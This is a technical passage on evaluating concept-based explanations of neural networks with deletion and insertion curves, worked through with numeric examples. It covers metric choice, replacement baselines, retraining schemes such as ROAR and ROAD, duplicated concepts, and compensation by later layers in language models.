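A tester can also remove the concept from the weights that multiply the activation. In the last layer, projecting the concept vector v out of the class's weight vector w changes the logit by the same amount as projecting v out of the activation a, because both edits subtract (a·v)(w·v)/(v·v). The weight edit is therefore not an independent check on this form of removal, but it applies to every input at once and leaves the activations unchanged.

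The two edits can give different logits if the concept vectors used to split the activation and weights are not at right angles. Suppose the concept vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the activation is (2, 1) and the weight vector is (3, 1), which gives a logit of 7. The activation is the sum of the two concept vectors, and the weight vector is twice the first plus the second. Removing the first concept's part from the activation leaves an activation of (1, 1) and a logit of 4. Removing it from the weights instead leaves a weight vector of (1, 1) and a logit of 3. Vielhaben and colleagues split both vectors in this way, but they use the parts of the weight vector to score concepts for a whole class, not for deletion.

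### Logit, probability or accuracy

Suppose the class in the four-concept example has a single rival whose logit stays at 2. Deletion in the right order then gives the following:

| Concepts removed | Logit | Probability | Correct class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.998 | yes |
| 1 | 4 | 0.88 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.27 | no |
| 3 | 0 | 0.12 | no |
| 4 | 0 | 0.12 | no |

The first concept accounts for half of the logit, yet removing it lowers the probability by only 0.12 and leaves the answer unchanged. Removing the second concept as well causes most of the fall in probability, although that concept contributes less to the logit.

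The logit is the best output for checking a ranking by contribution, because it changes in proportion to the contribution removed. But its scale differs between networks and classes, and it doesn't reflect changes in the other classes' logits. Probability does reflect them and always lies between 0 and 1, but it hardly moves while the model is very confident. Accuracy is easy to interpret and corresponds to what a user would notice, but on a single image it shows only whether the answer has changed. Deleting the concept that contributes 3 before the one that contributes 4 therefore gives the same accuracy curve as the correct order, whereas the area under the logit curve is 2.5 for the wrong order and 2.25 for the correct one.

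Measuring accuracy also makes concepts interact, even when their contributions to the logit add, because the answer changes only at a threshold. Insertion can therefore provide information that deletion does not, even in the last layer. In the example, the first concept alone restores the correct answer because its contribution of 4 exceeds the rival's 2, but removing it leaves the answer correct because the other concepts still contribute 4.

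### One ranking per image or one per class

Ranking concepts separately for each image tests the explanation of individual decisions, while using a single ranking for the whole class tests the more general claim that these concepts matter for zebras, for example, and not only for this zebra. The class test is harder to pass. Suppose one image gets a logit of 4 entirely from concept A, and another image of the same class gets 4 entirely from concept B. Ranking per image gives a deletion AUC of 1 on both. A class ranking with A first gives 1 on the first image and 3 on the second, for an average of 2, which is no better than a random order.

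The class ranking is not necessarily wrong in such a case. There may be no fixed order that suits all the images, which a researcher who wants to describe the class needs to know. But a comparison can mislead if it ranks concepts for each image with one method and for the whole class with another, as the concept-flipping experiments below do. The first method's curve may then be steeper only because its ranking is finer.

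### The number of concepts

Adding four concepts that contribute nothing to the example leaves the explanation unchanged, but the deletion curve becomes 8, 4, 1 and then six zeros. The same early fall now takes up half as much of the horizontal axis, so the AUC drops from 2.25 to 1.125, while the average for random orders stays at 4. A method can therefore improve its score by producing many such concepts. This matters most for SAEs, which have thousands of latents, nearly all of them inactive on any one input.

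Researchers set the number of concepts in different ways. ACE and CRAFT use 25 per class. Vielhaben and colleagues choose the number separately for each class, adding concepts until they cover half the squared length of the class's weight vector. This makes the sets comparable in how much of the classifier they span, but they can still differ in size. An axis that counts concepts would therefore mislead, so Vielhaben and colleagues use the fraction of deleted pixels instead. For curves drawn in activation space, a tester can compare sets of equal size, leave out concepts with a coefficient of zero, or report the output after a small, fixed number of removals.

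### Published deletion and insertion experiments

Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, applied concept curves to text. They trained the language model RoBERTa to label film reviews from the IMDB website as positive or negative. Because NMF needs non-negative activations, they added a function to the classification head that sets negative values to zero, and factorised that function's output. They ranked the concepts by total Sobol index, masked or restored them in that order, and recorded the logit. The ranked order gave better deletion and insertion curves than a random order, and much better ones than the reversed order. They repeated the test on 10 sets of 10,000 reviews and plotted the mean and standard deviation.

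The result supports the ranking, but it amounts to one finding, that Sobol order beats random order. Only a linear layer lies between these concepts and the logits, so the contributions add. An order that beats the random average by some margin must then lose to it by the same margin when reversed, and insertion must agree with deletion. The 10 sets also overlap, since they total 100,000 reviews and the whole collection holds only 50,000. Their spread shows how much the curve depends on the choice of reviews for one trained model, but it is weak evidence of whether another training run or factorisation would give the same result.

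Vielhaben and colleagues ran their concept-flipping test by editing pixels, using ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet50. They assigned each location in an image to its most active concept and deleted the regions in order of relevance for that image. An inpainting algorithm filled the holes using the surrounding pixels to keep the image realistic. Accuracy fell fastest with their main method, which clusters activations into subspaces, excluding PCA and another method restricted to orthogonal concepts, which both stalled after the first deletion. ACE was at a disadvantage because it has no relevance score for single images and had to use its class-wide order.

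They deliberately avoided the insertion test. An insertion curve starts from an image with everything removed, so the inpainting algorithm would have to generate nearly all of it, and the least realistic images would come where the curve is supposed to rise. Deletion has the same problem only near its end, when accuracy has usually already fallen.

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues ran both tests in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025). Their method, HU-MCD, keeps the subspaces of Vielhaben and colleagues' MCD but finds its concepts in regions outlined by the Segment Anything Model, a general tool for cutting images into objects and parts. It passes a mask through the network along with the image, so the layers ignore the hidden area and no fill-in colour is needed. The researchers used 50 validation images from each of the same ten classes, plotted accuracy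 against the fraction of deleted pixels, and compared HU-MCD with ACE, MCD and a random order.

HU-MCD outperformed both MCD and ACE on deletion. On insertion its lead over MCD narrowed, leaving it either ahead or about level, and ACE did hardly better than random. Grobrügge and colleagues say insertion is harder because it starts from a fully masked image. That is plausible, and ACE's result could then mean either that its top concepts are not enough for the network to recognise the class or that the network is poor at recognising any isolated fragment. The comparison covers only concepts present in at least 75% of the images, which makes the averages meaningful but excludes rare concepts that may be decisive where they occur. Later work has reassessed both methods.

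### Graded curves in Visual-TCAV

De Santis and colleagues removed one concept in ten steps of 0.1. They tested 49 concept-class pairs, with 200 images per pair, in the last convolutional layer of three ImageNet classifiers and of a network trained to classify celebrities by gender. At each position in the image, they measured the activation's component along the concept vector and subtracted the average component in random images. They removed the remainder only where it was positive.

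With a single concept there is no order, and insertion is just deletion read backwards, as De Santis and colleagues state themselves. They still report two areas. Their deletion AUC is the area under the logit curve, and their insertion AUC is the same area after subtracting the logit that remains at full removal. For ResNet50V2, the averages were:

| Importance rank of the concept | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Sum |
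|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.23 | 4.23 | 18.46 |
| 2 | 18.37 | 0.49 | 18.86 |
| 3 | 18.87 | 0.02 | 18.89 |

The last column is an added calculation. If a graded curve is a straight line, the two areas must add up to the starting logit. The sums are almost equal, which is consistent with nearly straight curves that start from similar logits. If the curves are nearly straight, fully removing the top concept lowers the logit by about 8.5, nearly half its starting value, and removing the third lowers it by 0.04. The insertion column is not independent evidence for these estimates.

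The importance ranks matched the deletion areas perfectly for ResNet50V2 and VGG16, with an average rank correlation of 1.00 per class, and less closely for InceptionV3, at 0.75. With three concepts per class, a random ranking would be right one time in six, so a correlation of 1.00 across several classes is unlikely to be chance. The gender classifier also scored 1.00, but each class had only two ranks, so a random ranking would be right half the time.

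### Conventions that change the meaning of a score

A lower deletion AUC is usually better. Bhusal and colleagues instead report the area over the accuracy curve, so a higher C-Del is better. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) also counts higher as better. It compares its own method, LAD, which fits concept vectors to names proposed by a language model, with three methods based on NMF. On 500 ImageNet classes, C-Del is 0.939 for FACE, 0.902 for LAD, 0.808 for CRAFT and 0.545 for ICE. A reader who assumed that lower is better would reverse the ranking, placing ICE first and FACE last.

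The scores are easier to interpret as numbers of concepts. LAD's insertion score is 0.973. If Akash and colleagues used the trapezoid rule with their default of 25 concepts, the highest possible score is 0.98, which requires the first concept alone to restore every prediction. A score of 0.973 then means that one concept is enough for at least four images in five. Yet a C-Del of 0.902, taken as the area over the curve, means that the prediction stays the same through about two removals on average. Several concepts must therefore each be enough to produce the class for many images, which neither score shows by itself. The insertion scores of all four methods lie between 0.907 and 0.973, so this measure has little room left to separate them.

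The order of insertion can cause a similar confusion. Researchers usually insert the most important concepts first. Inserting the least important first in the four-concept example would give an insertion AUC of 2.25 instead of 5.75. This equals the deletion AUC, because that order retraces the deletion curve backwards. A perfect ranking would then get the lowest possible insertion score, and a researcher who expected a high score would reject it.

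Even when the direction is settled, the scale of the area can vary. For the curve 8, 4, 1, 0, 0, the trapezoid rule gives an area of 2.25 if the axis runs from 0 to 1, and 9 if it runs from 0 to 4 concepts. The plain average of the five values is 2.6. These differences matter most when there are few concepts. Areas from two papers are comparable only if both used the same rule, axis, output and number of concepts.

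The starting value also affects the area. *Decompose the model* compared three ways of extracting concepts and found that its own method's deletion curve fell slowly at an early layer because its reconstruction started from the highest score. The paper therefore used the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC for a more balanced comparison, but this difference favours a high starting value. If all the contributions in the four-concept example were half as large, the ranking and the shape of the curve would stay the same, yet the deletion AUC would improve from 2.25 to 1.125 and the difference would worsen from 3.5 to 1.75. Dividing the deletion AUC by the starting logit gives 0.28 in both cases. This ratio reflects only the curve's shape, so the starting value needs to be reported separately.

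An insertion curve can also rise above the original output and come back down. *Decompose the model* observed this when it inserted concepts from one layer and measured a concept in the next. The concepts with positive contributions were inserted first and raised the value past its original level, then those with negative contributions brought it back. A correct ranking should produce this overshoot when some concepts lower the output, but the overshoot also raises the insertion AUC, so a set of concepts with large opposing contributions can score higher than a set without them.

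Averaging over images can hide an effect completely. If removing a concept lowers the logit from 8 to 5 on half of the images and raises it from 8 to 11 on the other half, the average curve is flat at 8. The third-ranked concepts in De Santis and colleagues' ResNet50V2 test had an average insertion AUC of 0.02. They may have had almost no effect on any image, or their effects may have cancelled out. For the second-ranked concepts in the gender classifier, the average was −0.07, so removing them slightly raised the class logit on average. Plotting the individual curves, or the average size of the change regardless of sign, would distinguish a concept that has no effect from one that raises the logit on some images and lowers it on others.

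Curves of different shapes can also have the same AUC. If a second set of concepts contributes 5, 2, 1 and 0, and the tester wrongly deletes the 1 before the 2, the logits are 8, 3, 2, 0 and 0, and the area is again 2.25. So a correct ranking of the first set and a faulty ranking of the second get the same score. The second set's curve falls further at the first step but has fallen less in total after the second, a difference that is visible in a plot but not in the AUC.

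## Choosing what replaces a removed concept

The second half of a network requires a number for every concept coefficient, so a tester who removes a concept has to replace its coefficient with another number. Most papers call this replacement value the baseline. The size of the effect of removing a concept depends on the replacement value, and two reasonable choices can produce opposite rankings of the same concepts.

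Suppose the logit for "dog" is y = 2u₁ + u₂, where u₁ is the coefficient of a "fur" concept and u₂ that of a "collar" concept. In one image u = (2, 3), so the logit is 7. Across all dog images, the mean coefficients are 1.8 for fur, which nearly every image contains, and roughly 0 for collars, which are rare. Setting a coefficient to zero lowers the logit by 4 for fur and by 3 for the collar. Setting it to its mean lowers the logit by only 0.4 for fur, because 2 is close to 1.8, but still by 3 for the collar. The order reverses, and so does the verdict of the AUC:

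| Order of deletion | Zero replacement | Mean replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Fur, then collar | 7, 3, 0 (AUC 3.25) | 7, 6.6, 3.6 (AUC 5.95) |
| Collar, then fur | 7, 4, 0 (AUC 3.75) | 7, 4, 3.6 (AUC 4.65) |

If a logit is a weighted sum of coefficients u_i with weights w_i, replacing u_i with r_i lowers the logit by w_i(u_i − r_i). The best deletion order sorts the concepts by this quantity. The optimality theorem for the penultimate layer covers only the case where every r_i is zero.

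### Zero, mean, resampled and inpainted values

Besides using zero or the mean, a tester can resample the coefficient by copying it from a randomly chosen input, and average the output over many draws. The tester can also inpaint the coefficient by predicting it from the remaining concepts. For inpainting in the example, suppose that images with this collar coefficient have an average fur coefficient of 2, and that images with this fur coefficient have an average collar coefficient of 0.2.

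| Replacement | Drop for fur | Drop for collar | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 3 | The effect of having this much of the concept rather than none |
| Mean | 0.4 | 3 | The effect of having more or less of it than usual |
| Resampled | 0.4 on average | 3 on average | The effect of having this input's value rather than another's |
| Inpainted | 0 | 2.8 | The effect of the part that the other concepts do not predict |

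The mean and resampled values give the same average drop here only because the output is linear. Suppose the output is 8 when a coefficient exceeds 1.5 and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is 0 in half the images and 2 in the other half, so its mean is 1. In an image where the coefficient is 2, replacing the coefficient with the mean lowers the output by 8. Resampling leaves the output at 8 half the time, so the average drop is 4. No image has a coefficient of 1, so using the mean tests the network on a value it never receives in normal use.

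The choice often matters less for sparse concepts. Most SAE latents are zero on nearly every input, so their mean is close to zero and a resampled value is usually zero. The replacements differ most for concepts that are always on, such as those in the FaCT experiments. If those concepts represent the average activation, as the researchers suspect, replacing them with their means would have left most of that activation in place.

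A tester who uses the mean must also decide which inputs to average over. The class mean is convenient because many discovery methods work on one class at a time. If the fur coefficient averages 1.8 over dogs but 0.3 over all images, the drop for fur is 0.4 with the class mean and 3.4 with the overall mean. The class mean shows what distinguishes this dog from other dogs, and would hide a concept that every dog shares. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports a similar effect in pixels. Filling each segment of an image with the segment's own mean colour hid less from the classifier than filling all the segments with one fixed colour, and the gap widened as the segments got smaller.

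Each resampled value is realistic on its own, but together the values can form combinations that no input has, such as a strong "dog's muzzle" with no "fur". Inpainting avoids such combinations, but it can put back the information the tester meant to remove.

### How the replacement changes rankings of pixel methods

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, dated June 2024 and posted in December 2025) measures how much the choice of replacement matters when the removed items are pixels. They generated more than 20,000 explanations using two ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet50V2 and a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

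They tried eleven replacements:

- single colours: zero, a random colour, the mean or median colour of the data set, and the mean colour of the image itself
- noise drawn from a uniform or a normal distribution
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- scrambled frequencies, with either the magnitudes or the phases of the image's Fourier transform permuted

The ResNet test compared more than 15 attribution methods by their deletion scores on over 2,000 validation images. The ranking changed substantially with the replacement, so a researcher could favour a method by choosing a replacement that suits it. Insertion scores, from 14,000 explanations, gave a much more stable ranking. On the transformer, with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations, deletion rankings were as unreliable as on the ResNet, and insertion rankings were slightly unstable too.

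The stability of insertion is less reassuring because most of its score comes from strongly out-of-distribution images. Picard and colleagues measured how far the edited image was out-of-distribution at each step, using the distance in the network's own features to the nearest training image. They then marked the steps where 80% of each curve's area accumulates. For deletion, these were a few early steps, when the image was still mostly intact, while for insertion they were mostly steps with strongly out-of-distribution images. The plot's caption presents 80% as the share they chose to mark, so the result is best read as "most of the insertion score" rather than as a precise measurement.

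Their explanation is that insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values. Whichever replacement the tester used, the methods that do best are those whose first few pixels make the image resemble inputs familiar to the network. If so, different replacements produce similar rankings because they share a bias, and a ranking that stays the same across replacements may still be unfaithful.

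Picard and colleagues then tested whether any replacement both removes information and keeps the image in distribution. They measured removal by how far the logits fell. None of the eleven replacements did both. Those that removed more information also moved images further from the training data. For most of the replacements they checked, the ResNet confidently assigned a class to an image containing only the replacement. A replacement that looks empty to a person, such as a plain grey square, can still act as evidence for a class.

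The trade-off may partly come from the measurements. An unfamiliar image can lower the logits even when the information is still there, and under this measure the drop would count as removed information. The experiment is convincing evidence of a problem with these replacements, but weaker evidence that every replacement must have it.

### The two propositions for linear models

Picard and colleagues also show that the instability does not require a deep network. For the linear model f(x) = x·w + b with zero replacement, their result is the pixel version of the optimality theorem for concepts. The best order sorts the pixels by x_i w_i, and the same four scores produce this order.

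In the paper's other proposition, the tester adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of setting it to zero. The noise doesn't replace the pixel's value, so the expected change in the linear model's output depends only on the weight w_i. Saliency (the plain gradient) and SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) both return w for a linear model, and the paper concludes that they minimise the deletion score.

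That conclusion appears to be backwards. The noise averages ½, so perturbing pixel i raises the expected output by w_i/2. With weights of 2 and 1 and an output of 7, perturbing the pixel with the larger weight first gives 7, 8 and 8.5, while the other order gives 7, 7.5 and 8.5. The lowest curve therefore comes from perturbing the smallest weights first, the reverse of the saliency order. If the noise averaged zero, the expected output would not change and every order would give the same curve.

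Even with this correction, the choice of replacement can decide which attribution method scores best, because the best order depends on x_i w_i for zero replacement and on w_i alone for added noise. The noise in the experiments overwrote pixels instead of being added to them. Overwriting lowers the expected output by w_i(x_i − ½), which can produce yet another order.

### A replacement made for one network

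Picard and colleagues propose a separate replacement image for each network. They search for an image whose penultimate activation is zero, so that only the last layer's biases contribute to the logits. To keep the image somewhat natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the data set and adjust only the phases. The resulting images look very different across networks, which supports their claim that what counts as a "blank" input depends on the network.

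Some researchers insist that the replacement should not depend on the image being explained. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the background is deleted, an inpainting model will fill it with more snow, so the deletion has no effect. If the dog is deleted instead, filling the gap with snow would add evidence. In another example, a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, reconstructed similar pictures from two very different masks, and both explanations received the same deletion score.

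According to their plot, the optimised image gives a better trade-off than the eleven other replacements, removing more information while staying closer to the training data. They give no numbers for the improvement, and they acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. A better trade-off also does not show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct.

### Which results apply to concept coefficients

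The argument for linear models applies directly to concepts in the penultimate layer, where the logit is a weighted sum of coefficients. Changing what replaces a removed concept there can reverse a ranking, as the dog example shows. Pixel experiments cannot establish how often this would change a published ranking of concepts, and the closest evidence from work on concepts, the collapse caused by always-on concepts in FaCT, is indirect.

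The out-of-distribution problem depends more on the layer. Only a weighted sum follows the penultimate layer, so an unusual activation there cannot make the logit behave erratically. After an earlier layer, the rest of the network is nonlinear, and its responses to an unfamiliar activation can be weak evidence of how it normally works. The pixel results are a reason for caution in those earlier layers.

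The finding about 80% of the insertion score and the measured trade-off do not carry over to activations, because both depend on particular colours, noise patterns and edges in images. An unusual activation might be more or less disruptive than an unusual image, and the effect needs to be measured separately for each layer.

The optimised replacement is much easier to produce in activation space. At the penultimate layer, a tester can set the whole activation to zero instead of searching for an image that does so. Only the constant terms then remain in the logits, but the activation may still be atypical. Its distance from the nearest training activation equals the length of the shortest training activation, which may be large. In an earlier layer, zero may not even be neutral, since the later layers could turn it into a confident prediction. The tester can check this by running the rest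 of the network once on the zero activation.

### Retraining the network on the altered inputs

Researchers can train the network to handle the replacement they use, instead of looking for a harmless one. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued for this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, where they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while networks trained from scratch on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the images, not from lost information.

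ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered images and measures their accuracy. If the explanation that scored the pixels is good, accuracy should fall sharply. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Only two methods, which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat the random ranking.

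ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods at five levels of removal on three data sets and trained five networks for each combination, or 1,350 networks in total. ROAR also evaluates these new networks rather than the one that produced the explanation. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why a network chose one class over another, objects that the result reveals more about which features matter in the data set than about the particular model.

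That objection is serious for concepts. Suppose the original classifier recognises a St Bernard only by its muzzle, although the ears would work equally well. If the muzzle concept is removed, a retrained classifier can use the ears, and accuracy stays high. ROAR would then rate the muzzle as unimportant, even though the original classifier depends on it. Retraining at the penultimate layer takes little compute because it involves only a linear classifier, but it still tests what information the activation encodes rather than what the original network uses.

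A better ROAR score can also come from changes that have nothing to do with the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed heatmaps with two standard filters before removing pixels. Smoothing adds no information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and in 76 with the other. This is probably because smoothing makes the removed pixels form solid patches, which are harder to compensate for than scattered pixels. On bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed and 28% when the removed half formed a rectangle.

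Concept coefficients at the penultimate layer have no positions in the image, so this bias does not apply to them. It could arise in earlier layers, where a concept has a coefficient at each location.

### Hiding the shape of the removed region

Retraining introduces another problem, because the new network can use the pattern of missing pixels as a clue. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object, so deleting the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can infer the side from the hole, so accuracy stays high and the correct explanation gets a poor score.

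One experiment measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network that saw only the masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one that saw full images.

Their remedy is to make the filled-in pixels hard to recognise as replacements. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal neighbours each have a weight of 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the averages form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly.

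With a fixed fill colour and retraining, removing the most relevant pixels first gave rankings that were almost uncorrelated (−0.01) with those from removing the least relevant first. The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made rankings with and without retraining similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting method ROAD (RemOve And Debias). ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

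Agreement between removal orders is evidence of consistency but not of faithfulness. Song and colleagues repeated their smoothing test on ROAD, and the scores improved in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons. Filling pixels from their neighbours also preserves information, as in the husky example.

A similar leak can occur with concepts if a tester ranks them separately for each image and retrains the classifier. Zebra images might lose "stripes" first, so the retrained classifier could identify a zebra by a stripes coefficient fixed at its mean. Replacing a sparse concept with zero would reveal less, because most images of other animals already have a stripes coefficient of zero. A network that is not retrained cannot learn the pattern of deletions, although that pattern can still affect its output.

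### Fine-tuning on random deletions

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) take a middle course. They fine-tune the network once on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share β of each input. Since these deletions do not depend on any explanation, the network cannot learn an explanation method's masks, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every method. During the test, they remove a random subset of the features that the explanation marks as important, never more than β of the input, so the edited inputs resemble those from fine-tuning.

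For 25 concepts and β = 0.2, a tester could remove at most five at once. If the explanation marked ten concepts as important, each trial would remove a new random selection of up to five of them, and the score would be the average over the trials. This limit keeps the activations close to those the model normally produces, but it leaves out the later part of an ordinary deletion curve, where more than five concepts are removed.

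To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues degraded existing explanations with increasing amounts of random error, so that the correct ranking was known in advance. They report that F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures on images, text and time series. Ordinary deletion sometimes scored completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

This is stronger evidence than agreement between two removal orders, because there is a right answer to compare with. But the fine-tuned network is a substitute for the original. A tester should at least check that the two networks give similar outputs on unedited inputs. Even if they do, they may rely on different concepts.

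### Combining insertion and deletion

In 2024, Blücher and colleagues proposed another repair, Symmetric Relevance Gain, which does not change the network. It subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score to try to cancel most of the replacement's influence. In their tests with six attribution methods, it made the rankings more consistent.

Picard and colleagues tried the same idea with 12 attribution methods, 10 replacements and 14,000 explanations, and found that the ranking still depended on the replacement. They think the earlier tests looked stable because those tests used only replacements that remove little information.

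Subtraction cannot solve the problem in general, as the dog example shows. With zero replacement, the combined score is 0.5 for deleting fur first and −0.5 for deleting the collar first. With mean replacement, the scores are −1.3 and 1.3. Subtraction removes a constant offset, but which order scores higher still depends on the replacement.

### Controlling how much information remains

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, address a different bias in tests of language models. The tests they examined keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score, and set the embeddings (the vectors that represent the words) of the rest to zero, so a method that gives every word a high score keeps more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and several gradient methods only about 20,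 so the comparison partly measured how much text was left.

Their correction, posted in January, raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target π. For scores of 0.25 and 0.81 and a target of 0.7, α is 0.5, because the square roots are 0.5 and 0.9. Repeating this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a curve, and at each target all methods keep the same expected number of words. In tests with Llama and Mistral models, most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained.

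Huang and Chan acknowledge that equalising the amount of text does not make the edited text natural. In their results on a set of yes-or-no questions, for example, partial deletion changed one model's output more, on average, than setting every word to zero. This happened with all the attribution methods, including random scores, so the size of the change was not a simple measure of how much information was missing.

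The correction is still useful for concepts. Two rankings are easier to compare if each deletion step removes the same number of concepts, or the same share of the activation's squared length. Otherwise, one curve may be steeper only because its steps are larger.

### Reading several curves together

None of these repairs shows which replacement is right, so a tester should draw the curve with several, keeping the concepts, inputs and output the same. Zero, the overall mean and resampled values take little enough compute to use every time, and inpainting is worth adding when concepts tend to occur together. Researchers who need one headline number for a paper should choose the replacement before they see the curves.

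The tester should also measure how unusual the edited activations are at each step. A simple measure is the distance to the nearest training activation, compared with the same distance for unedited test activations. Suppose this distance is at most 10 for 95% of unedited activations. If the edited ones stay within 10 for the first four deletions but reach 25 by the sixth, the first four steps are the most trustworthy part of the curve. The tester can also report how much of the AUC comes from the later steps. The distance can miss changes that only later layers are sensitive to, so it helps to measure it again at a later layer.

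| What the curves show | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| A steep fall with zero, almost none with the mean | The output depends on the concept, but this input has about the usual amount of it |
| Different falls with the mean and resampled values | The network responds nonlinearly, and the mean may be a value that inputs rarely have |
| A steep fall with zero, the mean and resampled values, but none with inpainting | The remaining concepts already predict this one |
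| A steep fall only where activations become unusual | The fall may come from the unusual activation, not from the loss of the concept |
| Similar falls with every replacement, and activations that stay typical | The result does not hinge on the replacements tested |

These readings are starting points for further tests. Removing an important concept can itself make activations unusual, so a large distance does not prove that the fall is an artefact.

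When two replacements rank the concepts differently, both rankings can be correct. In the dog example, the zero curve accounts for the whole logit of 7, and fur contributes the most to it. An average dog image has a logit of 3.6, and the mean curve accounts for only the remaining 3.4, nearly all of which comes from the collar.

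## Concepts that duplicate, overlap or mix with one another

The effect of removing a concept depends on what remains in the network, no matter what value replaces the concept. An attribution curve can therefore mislead if another concept has the same function, if later layers compensate for the removal, or if the discovery method has mixed several of the network's own variables into one direction.

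### Two concepts that do the same job

Suppose a network recognises dogs by the muzzle or the ears and needs only one of them. Let a and b be the coefficients of those two concepts and c the coefficient of a "fur" concept, with

score = 10·max(a, b) + 2c

In an image where all three coefficients are 1, the score is 12. Removing only the muzzle or only the ears leaves the score at 12, because the other still supplies the 10. Removing the fur lowers it by 2, so the occlusion scores for the muzzle, ears and fur are 0, 0 and 2. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 2, because the muzzle adds 10 in the half of the orders where it comes before the ears and nothing in the other half.

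| Ranking | Deletion curve | Deletion AUC | Insertion curve | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: fur, muzzle, ears | 12, 10, 10, 0 | 8.67 | 0, 2, 12, 12 | 6.67 |
| Shapley: muzzle, ears, fur | 12, 12, 2, 0 | 6.67 | 0, 10, 10, 12 | 8.67 |

The average deletion AUC over all orders is 8.22, so the occlusion ranking does worse than a random one, even though each occlusion score is correct for a single removal. The Shapley ranking has the lowest AUC, yet its deletion curve is flat at the first step because the ears are enough without the muzzle. The muzzle still matters, since it alone raises the score from 0 to 10 on the insertion curve.

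Removing concepts jointly also exposes the duplicate. Removing the muzzle and the ears together lowers the score by 10, though removing either one alone doesn't change it. Testing every pair takes 300 tests for 25 concepts, but about 134 million for the 16,384 latents of a large SAE. It takes far fewer tests to remove one suspect concept and then score all the others again. With the muzzle gone, the occlusion score of the ears rises from 0 to 10, while that of the fur stays at 2. If any one of three concepts is enough to keep the score up, this test misses the duplication, and the tester has to remove two of them before the third shows an effect.

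Duplicate concepts can differ in strength. If the ears' coefficient were 0.9, gradient times coefficient would assign 10 to the muzzle, 0 to the ears and 2 to the third concept. The ears would get 0 because a slight change in the weaker duplicate does not affect the maximum. Deleting the concepts from highest to lowest attribution would take the model's score from 12 to 11, then 9, then 0. The ears would be deleted last, although they account for 9 of the 11 points that remain once the muzzle is gone.

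*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes this situation as an OR gate. The paper is about circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a particular behaviour, and argues that methods based on removal cannot fully recover OR gates. It also notes that a circuit needs only one input of each OR gate to be faithful, but all of them to be complete. A short list of concepts could therefore leave out the ears and still reproduce the score.

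### Later layers that make up for a loss

A later component may also contribute more after a tester ablates an earlier one. Researchers have studied this mainly in language models. Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. These components add their outputs to a running sum, from which the model computes its logits. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to a logit. Its total effect is the change in the logit when a tester ablates the component and recomputes the later layers.

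McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two effects in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then recorded how the direct effects of later layers changed. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation tracked the ablated layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit accounted for 92% of the variance.

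Compensation by later layers changes the shape of a deletion curve. Suppose a component directly contributes 5 to a logit of 10. Removing it would lower the logit to 5 without compensation, but only to 8.5 if later layers restore 70% of the loss. If the tester then removes the component that compensated, the extra 3.5 disappears along with that component's usual contribution. The curve therefore falls slowly at first and then steeply, and part of the first component's effect is attributed to the second. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a weak ablation effect as proof that a component is unimportant, but add that ablation remains informative because the compensation is usually incomplete.

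Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour in several model families when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was partial and varied greatly between tokens (words or pieces of words). On some tokens the later components overcorrected, so removing a helpful head raised the correct answer's logit.

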